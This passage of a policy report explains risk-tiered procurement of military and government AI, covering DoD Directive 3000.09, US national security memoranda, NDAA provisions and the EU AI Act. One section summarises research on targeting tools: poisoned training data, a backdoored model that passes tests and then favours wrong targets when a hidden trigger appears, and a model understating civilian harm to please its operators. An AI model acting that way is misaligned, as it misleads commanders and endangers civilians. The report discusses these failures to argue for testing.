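# Scaling the Scrutiny of AI Purchases to the Decisions They Support

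## Why scrutiny is scaled to the decision, and the terms used

Risk-tiered procurement means sorting purchases by how much harm a failure could do and requiring more proof for the dangerous ones. Medical regulators and safety engineers have worked this way for decades. Governments and armed forces now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), which they buy for jobs as different as forecasting demand for spare parts and proposing targets for air strikes.

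US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Department of Defense had reported 378 separate uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 review of the department's safeguards. People who can judge such systems are scarce. That same February, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The office was not expected to examine every system itself, because the department leaves most of the day-to-day work to its services and agencies. But officials at all five agencies in GAO's acquisitions review,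 including the Defense Department, also described trouble getting data scientists and software engineers.

### The buyer's problem

If a buyer scrutinized every purchase as closely as a missile, harmless tools would take longer to buy, and federal buying is already slow. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard purchasing rules can take two years to award, with up to a year for approval alone. Market research and contract approval cause those delays, not testing, so the two years are only a rough guide to how much time heavy testing of every purchase would take. That time would presumably be added to the existing delays.

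Heavy procedure also leads buyers to work around it. A team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for natural hazards, but found that it would miss key deadlines if it awarded a new contract. It used an existing contract instead, and so could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. A new contract would have allowed better terms.

The Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees whether weapons work in the field, lost nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list that year. In interviews for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff described taking on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and warned that weapons were now more likely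 to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This is the staff's forecast, not a count of failures. If the office also had to examine 378 AI uses at the same depth, the weapons would be unlikely to get more attention.

Light scrutiny for every purchase, on the other hand, is too little for high-stakes uses. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected cases cannot show how common such gaps are, but they included automatic target recognition, where an unnoticed error could kill someone.

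A buyer can also pay for more reviews without getting more scrutiny. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the Pentagon's chief AI office, describes a hypothetical robot that passes two reviews. A security team probes the software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a doctored image could fool the robot's vision and send it into a dangerous manoeuvre, even though the developer has re-run tests and written near-identical reports to satisfy each office.

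Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, worry that states will think they must choose between buying quickly and keeping their legal commitments. Tiers of scrutiny let a state avoid making that choice once for all purchases. It assigns its few experts to the systems whose errors would be grave and lets the rest through quickly with basic checks.

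### Terms

A *tier* is a class of purchases that must all meet the same minimum scrutiny. *Consequence* is the harm that follows if the supported decision is wrong, judged by its severity, the number of people it affects and how far it can be reversed. A *decision support system* is software whose output informs a decision that a person formally takes. *Assurance* is evidence, from tests, documents and independent review, that a system does what its use requires.

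Kapusta and colleagues similarly define assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, but they add the condition that it stays within its defined scope. This matters to a buyer because evidence gathered for one use may be worth little for another.

They also define risk, which combines how severe a mishap would be with how probable it is. Consequence covers only the severity. The tier is based on consequence because a buyer has to choose it before anyone has tested the system, and the error rate is one of the things that testing should reveal. If a low error rate could lower the tier, a vendor who merely claimed one would be placed in a tier where nobody checks the claim.

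### Five purchases

Five invented purchases make the differences concrete.

| Purchase | Decision it supports | Who takes the decision | Whom an error harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecaster | How many of each part to stock at each depot | A supply officer | Units whose vehicles stand idle; taxpayers, if parts go unused |
| Recruitment screener | Which applicants get an interview | A recruiting officer | Applicants whom the service wrongly turns away |
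| Intelligence report sorter | Which reports to read first | An analyst | People whom a missed warning would have protected; people whom a false lead puts under suspicion |
| Target-nomination tool | What, or whom, to strike | A commander, with advice from targeting staff | Civilians at or near a wrongly chosen target; friendly troops |
| Autonomous interceptor | Whether to fire at an incoming object | The machine, after a commander switches it on | The crew of a misidentified aircraft; people under the debris; people it fails to defend |

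The forecaster, the screener, the sorter and the target-nomination tool are decision support systems. The interceptor is not one, because it has to fire faster than a person could approve each shot. The commander decides only where and when to turn it on.

The forecaster looks harmless partly because a mechanic still decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly. If the forecaster underestimates demand for a helicopter part, the helicopter stays on the ground. A forecaster whose output fed into the mechanic's decision would be a different purchase. It is harder to judge how much scrutiny the report sorter needs. Reading order matters little in itself, but the reports at the top may influence a raid or an arrest, and the analyst may never see the ones at the bottom.

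A cruder split would separate combat from everything else. Goussac and Boulanin draw roughly this line in their study, setting aside logistics, health services and human resources because AI in military operations raises concerns under international law that most support functions do not. This works as a first cut for the forecaster, but it puts the recruitment screener in the same category, even though the screener can deny thousands of people a career.

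### Other ways to sort purchases

Consequence takes judgement to assess, which is a real drawback. Buyers have easier yardsticks to hand, and each of them misplaces some purchases.

Price is the most familiar basis for scaling scrutiny. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that the Pentagon's test office has a statutory duty to oversee operational testing for all major defence acquisition programs. US law defines that class mainly by cost, which is sensible enough for ships and aircraft, but software is different. If the spare-parts forecaster served a whole army and cost $300 million, while the target-nomination tool was a $2 million addition to a licence the command already held, a price threshold would send the forecaster to the top tier and might miss the targeting tool altogether. Agencies also sometimes receive AI they did not order. The General Services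 Administration, which buys for the whole US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and officials told GAO that the vendor had added a chatbot that no requirement called for.

Sorting AI purchases by technology, with one tier for language models and another for simple statistics, would group together decisions that need very different scrutiny. In August 2025 the General Services Administration reported an agreement with the AI company Anthropic for government-wide use, part of a set of partnerships that promised chatbots and more efficient administration. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, in Operation Epic Fury through a military platform called Maven Smart System. An office memo and a military operation would fall in the same tier if Claude had a part in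 both.

Degree of autonomy, meaning how much the machine does without a person, is a better basis for scaling scrutiny, since a person in the loop may catch mistakes. But it still ranks systems wrongly in some cases. If the forecaster placed its own orders without approval, it would be more autonomous than the target-nomination tool, which only makes suggestions, yet its worst error would be less serious, a warehouse full of the wrong filters. It is better for the buyer to work out what an error would do first, then raise or lower the tier based on autonomy.

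Security rules are usually based on data sensitivity, which can miss serious risks. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a power plant that serves a large military installation. Tampering with the plant's live sensor readings, or losing them, could be catastrophic, even though disclosing them would do no harm. A buyer who looked only at secrecy would rank software that reads those sensors below a tool that files confidential memos.

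### Where the idea comes from

Tiered scrutiny has a long record in medicine. US drug law generally treated all drugs alike. When Congress turned to medical devices in 1976, it created three risk categories and required approval before sale only for the highest, according to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The categories came from a government study known as the Cooper Committee report, and Tarver's *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (2026) adds that injuries linked to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, spurred the legislation. Every device must meet baseline controls, but about 74 per cent of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, are exempt from notifying the regulator before sale, according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. The class depends on what the device is for as well as on what it is. For example, a scalpel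 for cutting tissue and one labelled for cutting the cornea have different indications for use, which can affect how they are classified.

Industrial engineers faced the problem in the 1980s, when factories and chemical plants began to use programmable electronics for safety functions such as emergency shutdown, often with poor planning and weak validation. The international standard that followed, now called IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. According to Ron Bell, a former chair of the standard's working group, a protection system at level 1 may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times that it is needed, and one at level 4 between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. The level depends on how much the plant relies on the system for safety. The plant's own safety target depends on factors such as the severity of injury and the number of people in danger, which are close to consequence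 as defined above.

Analog Devices' engineering blog post *What are Safety Integrity Levels?* argues that if everything were built to level 4, nobody could afford the products, so nobody would be safer. According to Bell, engineers often cannot quantify the chance that complex software will fail, so they have relied on rules about how to design and build it. The ranking of levels therefore transfers to AI more easily than the failure rates do.

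FIPS 199, the security standard with the power-plant example, introduced tiers to federal computing in 2004. An agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and a threat to life counts as high. If a system holds several kinds of information, it takes the highest rating among them for each of the three losses, a rule NIST calls the high water mark. The standard leaves two gaps for AI purchases. It excludes classified information and national security systems, which include much military AI. It also rates only the harm from a security breach, but a target-nomination tool can pick the wrong house even when its data is intact and no one has broken in.

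The closest precedent is a grid for medical software, which IMDRF (2025), the forum in which the world's medical device regulators meet, dates to 2014. As FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes it, the grid classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role the software's output plays in the decision. For a critical condition, software that treats or diagnoses falls in category IV, the highest. Software that drives the doctor's management of the case falls in III, and software that only informs it falls in II. For a condition that is not serious, the same three roles fall in II, I and I. Software that only informs a decision about a critical condition therefore ranks the same as software that diagnoses a non-serious one. Price and programming technique do not affect the category.

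### The buyer's steps

A buyer who sorts AI purchases by consequence works in this order:

1. **Check the binding rules.** Law or policy already fixes the treatment of some purchases. DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, the EU AI Act and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework differ in what they sort, so one purchase can fall under several schemes and another under none.
2. **Score the consequence.** Where no rule settles the tier, the buyer works out whom a wrong decision would harm, how badly, and whether anyone could put it right.
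3. **Weigh human review.** A person who can really catch errors may justify a lower tier. The buyer considers this only after scoring the consequence, so that a promise of review cannot hide how bad an error would be.
4. **Set the evidence and the contract terms.** The tier determines what the vendor must prove and what the buyer may test later. Both belong in the contract before anyone signs it, as the FEMA team found out.
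5. **Check the classification.** The program office, the team that runs the purchase, usually proposes the tier, and it usually wants the tool soon. Someone without that interest should look at the tier again.
6. **Reclassify on change.** A new use, a new model or a new setting can move a system to another tier long after the purchase. The spare-parts forecaster would need a fresh look on the day a commander started using it to decide which units were fit to fight.

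## Checking the US rules for weapons and intelligence

The first binding rule to check for the American armed forces is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text took effect on January 25, 2023. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, due in early September, but no revised directive appears to have come out by early December, so program offices still have to work from the 2023 text.

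Much of that text divides duties among Pentagon offices, and its procedure for sorting purchases is fairly short. The buyer determines whether the purchase is a weapon system, then who selects its targets, then whether one of four exemptions applies.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not their force is lethal. It excludes:

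- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, however autonomous
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- any other system that is not a weapon system

The last exclusion removes most of the AI that a defence ministry buys from the directive's scope, including the spare-parts forecaster, the recruitment screener and the intelligence report sorter. Some of the other exclusions have little to do with how much harm an error could cause. The directive doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone that finds targets for artillery, because the drone carries no weapon. It also doesn't cover software that spreads by itself through an enemy's power network, even if the software could cut the electricity to a hospital.

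### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The weapon is still autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

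A specific group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of tank is too broad to count. If an operator launches a drone against six tanks on a certain road, the operator has selected the targets, so the drone is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself the whole way. If the operator instead sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in an area of 20 square kilometres, the drone selects the targets and counts as autonomous.

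In a semi-autonomous weapon, a machine can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile in the last part of its flight. The operator has to keep control of the decision to select targets.

The directive's categories don't depend on how much damage a weapon could do. A missile that can level an apartment block is semi-autonomous if an officer chose the block, while a small drone with a grenade-sized charge is autonomous if it finds and attacks vehicles by itself. These categories are reasonable if the main worry is a machine attacking something its commander didn't intend, which is what the directive is meant to prevent.

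The rules also define autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do. A drone whose software could choose its own targets might therefore pass as semi-autonomous if the program office states that the drone has no intended autonomous mode.

### Exemptions from senior review

Senior review is the approval by top Pentagon officials that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons. Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

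1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select and engage only materiel, which roughly means equipment as opposed to people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
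4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link would be an example.

"Operator-supervised" means an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator does not have to approve each shot.

An exempt weapon must still go through the department's ordinary approval process and meet the directive's testing requirements. These apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the service takes and whether or not the Pentagon's test office oversees the program. The service must verify hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Later changes need further testing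 to show they have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive in effect has three tiers. It sets no requirements for systems outside its scope, requires testing for most covered weapons, and requires both testing and senior review for some autonomous weapons.

The program office is supposed to document why an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. If the office is unsure, its service can seek advice from a working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists. The group advises on request, so an office that feels sure may never get a second opinion.

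### What the reviewers check

A weapon that needs senior review must be approved before formal development and again before fielding. For a major program, formal development starts at the decision point known as Milestone B. A weapon is fielded when a service makes it available for operational use, which includes sending a prototype to a war zone for that purpose.

Three officials must approve at each of the two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

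| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface and the training allow this in practice |
| Limits on an attack | The system keeps to the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or seeks operator input | No separate check |
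| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
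| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear to trained operators |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | The planned use is consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second mostly covers results. A buyer could use the same sequence for any high-stakes system, because adding a missing abort control to a design is much cheaper than adding it to a finished weapon.

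At this stage, the directive requires testing to be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended attack or of an outsider interfering with the system. It requires the same of the design safeguards for every weapon it covers, and it refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard. But it provides no scale of its own, so two program offices could set different standards for similar weapons.

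The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also hard to apply. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring broad human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, but not manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites her reading and gives the example of a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then works by itself.

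### Modified weapons and urgent needs

A modified weapon needs new approvals, both before development and before fielding, if it differs so substantially from the approved version that it falls outside the scope of the original approval. The differences that count are in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive does not define "substantially", so one official might treat retraining an image classifier on pictures of a new vehicle as a routine update, while another might treat it as a new target set.

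If a service adds autonomy to a weapon that never went through senior review, the modified weapon also needs that review unless one of the four exemptions covers it. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or alter a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checks. The directive does not list its separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality among the requirements that can be waived, so on paper they still apply. The directive also does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last.

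The secretary of defense must now notify the congressional defence committees of waivers, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The secretary must send the notice in writing within 30 days of a waiver and include the reason for it, a description of the weapon or technology and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Congress cannot veto a waiver, and it may learn of one only after the weapon is in use.

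Little is known about how often the senior review is used. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed it. When reporters asked again in September 2023, a spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now receives annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and will until the end of 2029, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

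The 2019 statement would mean that the top tier stayed empty for about seven years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the services built nothing that belonged there or whether the exemptions and the definition of semi-autonomy covered everything they built. Either way, buyers have no public example of evidence that satisfied the reviewers.

### The interceptor and the target-nomination tool

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. No such review is needed if an earlier approval covers the weapon or one of the four exemptions applies.

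The interceptor is a weapon system, and it is autonomous because it selects its own targets. If it protects a staffed air base from missiles and drones, and an operator can stop it from firing, the second exemption applies. The interceptor then needs testing but no senior review, even though a mistake could bring down an airliner. The exemption depends on what the weapon is used to attack, regardless of what it might hit by accident.

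Small changes would remove the exemption. Without the abort control, the interceptor would no longer be operator-supervised and would need senior review. It would also need review if a commander used it against the people launching the drones, because people are not materiel. An interceptor guarding an unoccupied depot would need review too, which is slightly odd because debris there would endanger fewer people. The exemption seems to rest more on the urgency of protecting troops than on the harm an error could do.

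Officials will probably feel pressure to find such weapons exempt. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 5 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. It still provides for legal reviews, but an official who sends an interceptor to senior review may now have to report a delay that finding it exempt would have avoided.

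The target-nomination tool is harder to classify, because separate aircraft or missiles carry out the strikes. The directive's coverage depends on whether the tool is part of a weapon system. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define that term, and the dictionary has described a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the equipment, people and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of that equipment. But if the software runs on a server at headquarters and supplies lists to many units, it is not obviously part of any one weapon. The more natural reading is that the directive does not cover the tool.

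| Purchase as set up | Class under the directive | Testing duties | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | Exempt |
| Same interceptor at an unstaffed depot | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | Required |
| Target-nomination tool on a headquarters server | Probably not a weapon system | None | None |
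| Same software built into a weapon, with a person selecting each target | Semi-autonomous | Yes | Exempt |
| Same software, with a weapon that attacks its nominations automatically | Autonomous | Yes | Required |

The software in the third and fourth rows could run the same code, make the same errors and put the same civilians at risk, but the directive would give the program office testing duties in only one case. General rules still apply to the headquarters version, including the department's ethical principles for AI, which include testing throughout a system's life. But GAO's survey of ten Pentagon uses found that program offices do not always turn those principles into requirements.

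### Whether to extend the directive to targeting tools

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes the fullest case for closing this gap. They argue that policymakers have paid these tools little attention because a person still authorizes each strike, and that this is a mistake because the software has already shaped the decision by the time the person sees it. In their invented example, analysts ask a system to find targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with confidence levels and estimates of harm to civilians, and then suggests which aircraft and munitions to use. The commander makes the formal decision, but nearly everything they know about the target has come through the system.

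Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list ways such a system could fail. An enemy could corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. A tampered model could behave well in tests and then favour the wrong targets when a hidden trigger appears. A model might understate expected civilian harm because its operators would prefer a lower estimate. They say that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced general-purpose models, and that the failures could plausibly affect military tools. This is a good reason to test for them, but it does not establish how often a fielded targeting tool would go wrong, or that an older, narrower image classifier would fail in the same ways.

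Their proposed update to the directive has four parts. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack that involves AI target generation. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep logs and readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the system as a means or method of warfare. The accountability rule and the logs seem to require little work compared with how much they would help an investigator after a bad strike. Reviewing every target at every stage would take far more work. If a command bought the tool to process more targets than its staff could handle, careful review of each one might remove much of the benefit.

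Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional strike planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. An AI system may weigh the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. Clark also said that the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision support for strike planning in the war in Iran. Extra scrutiny of the tool would then partly make up for the checks that planners used to provide without a written requirement.

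Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". He also worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved. A rule that sets duties by tier and lets better evidence satisfy them would be less likely to become outdated than one that bans particular functions.

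*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further and argues for treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would settle the question of the headquarters server, because the software, the sensors that supply it and the missile would all belong to one system.

Under the present definitions, however, that change alone would require testing but not senior review. A person would still approve each target, so the chain would count as semi-autonomous and the first exemption would apply. To require senior review as well, the Pentagon would have to decide what counts as a person selecting a target. An officer who approves 40 names from a machine's list in 20 minutes has formally selected 40 targets, but someone could also say that the machine selected them and the officer failed to object.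 CSIS's proposal includes a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and how it treats target selection would probably matter more than how broadly the term "weapon system" is defined.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite. There is a good practical argument for a small change. The existing definition of semi-autonomy already covers software that finds, identifies and points out targets, so long as it belongs to a weapon. One added sentence could apply the testing duties to software that does those jobs without being part of a weapon. The three senior officials would not have to examine every planning tool, and the department would not have to reargue definitions that its program offices have used for years. This change would fix the mismatch between the third and fourth rows of the table, but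 it would not settle the case of the officer with 40 names.

A program office can test a stand-alone targeting tool as if the directive's testing duties applied to it, without waiting for the outcome. Nothing in the directive prevents a buyer from doing more than it requires.

### Intelligence and other national security uses

A tool that ranks intelligence reports or flags travellers as suspicious is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. From October 2024 until June 2026, such uses had their own rules under President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The memorandum established governance frameworks for AI, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. The framework published alongside the memorandum sorted AI by what an agency used it for.

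Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Other uses were prohibited unless agencies met certain conditions. Using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike required rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and intelligence analysis based solely on AI output had to carry a warning telling readers so.

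The next category was high-impact uses, in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety or rights. Examples included labelling a person a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action. Agencies had to assess the risks of such uses, test the systems in realistic conditions, train operators and monitor performance after deployment.

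This comes much closer than the directive to sorting by consequence. If the report sorter only put an analyst's reading in order, it would probably have fallen outside the high-impact class. If it began marking the people named in those reports as threats, it would have entered the class even if the underlying model stayed the same. A targeting tool that estimated civilian casualties would have needed testing even if it was not part of a weapon.

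On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it with a policy meant to speed up AI adoption. The new memorandum contains no list of prohibited or high-impact uses. It requires national security agencies to rigorously test and verify their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not scale those duties to the harm an error could do. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

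NSPM-11 left the details to documents that officials had to produce within 90 days, by September 3:

- **An updated Directive 3000.09.** The Pentagon must then review it every year.
- **A policy for AI in national security systems.** The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to write it and include implementation and reporting requirements.
- **A classified annex** on sensitive national security issues.

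The White House also set an October 3 deadline for standardized methods of testing AI for national security. Officials were to submit the methods for internal review before any publication, so outsiders might not see them even if the work was finished on time.

The updated directive does not seem to be public, and it is unclear whether the policy for national security systems has been issued. Some of the new rules may be classified, so a program office should ask its agency's lawyers. The White House wanted the policy to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, so the civilian test for high-impact AI is a sensible substitute until a buyer has the policy. The test may not bind the buyer of the report sorter, but it is probably the best available guide to what the policy will require.

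In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire involving targeting recommendation systems, as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops.

### What Congress has passed and what is pending

Congress writes most of its rules on military AI into the yearly defence authorization act. The acts in force mainly require the Pentagon to keep Congress informed. Basumallik and colleagues describe a provision from fiscal year 2024 that requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so the committees should learn of a revision even if the public does not.

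The bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to set or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this covers operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies the provision as Section 1513 and notes that it includes revisions to Directive 3000.09. The provision would clearly cover the target-nomination tool, but it leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon, so the amount of scrutiny the tool would get is uncertain.

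The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific. As Liang describes it, the bill would write the 2023 review process into law. Covered systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it is unclear who would do the work.

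The repository would be especially useful to buyers. A program office that wants to know how often similar systems have failed now has to rely largely on the vendor or its own contacts.

Neither bill is law, according to the available public record. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it, citing objections to the war in Iran. A motion to take up the Senate's bill failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The last action LegiScan lists is another motion to take up the bill, on July 27. A buyer should check the final text before relying on either version.

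Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, already in force, would sort AI purchases more broadly. It requires a Pentagon team to create a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027, with levels of assessment that depend on the risk of the final use. This seems very close to tiering by consequence. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act does not define this risk, so the team has to decide what it means.

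The act also requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The spare-parts forecaster could easily meet that threshold, since supply officers at every depot log in, but a target-nomination tool used by 60 people at one headquarters would not. The act leaves unclear whether the framework applies to smaller systems, and the 2028 deadline would not cover them.

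## Checking the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by their intended use, regardless of how many people use them. It covers civilian uses, including the recruitment software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The Act makes two parties responsible. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. In most purchases the vendor is the provider and the buyer is the deployer, but a ministry that builds its own tool is both.

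The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the heaviest duties to December 2027 at the earliest. But a program office needs to know a system's class now, because a contract signed in 2026 may well still be running when those duties begin.

### The Act's classes

- **Prohibited practices.** Examples are social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a personal profile, and reading employees' emotions for anything but medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus added AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026.
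- **High-risk AI systems.** Organisations may sell and use these, but they carry the heaviest duties.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** A chatbot has to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, for example, and deepfakes need a label.
- **Everything else.** The Act asks little here beyond a general duty to help staff understand the AI they work with.

A system can belong to two classes at once. A chatbot that decides who qualifies for a benefit is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a chatbot.

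The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many products. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate their safety and report incidents. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Omnibus left these rules and the Act's risk classes in place. The model rules apply whatever a customer does with the model, so a vendor's claim that its recruitment tool runs on a compliant model is no evidence that the tool picks candidates fairly.

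### Two routes into the high-risk class

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI in a medical device is a typical case. The EU narrowed this route in the Omnibus. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to its own legislation, and the European Commission must add comparable AI requirements there that apply by August 2028.

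Government buyers will more often encounter the other route, a list of uses in Annex III. The list is divided into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

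| Area | Listed uses | A nearby use that escapes the class |
|---|---|---|
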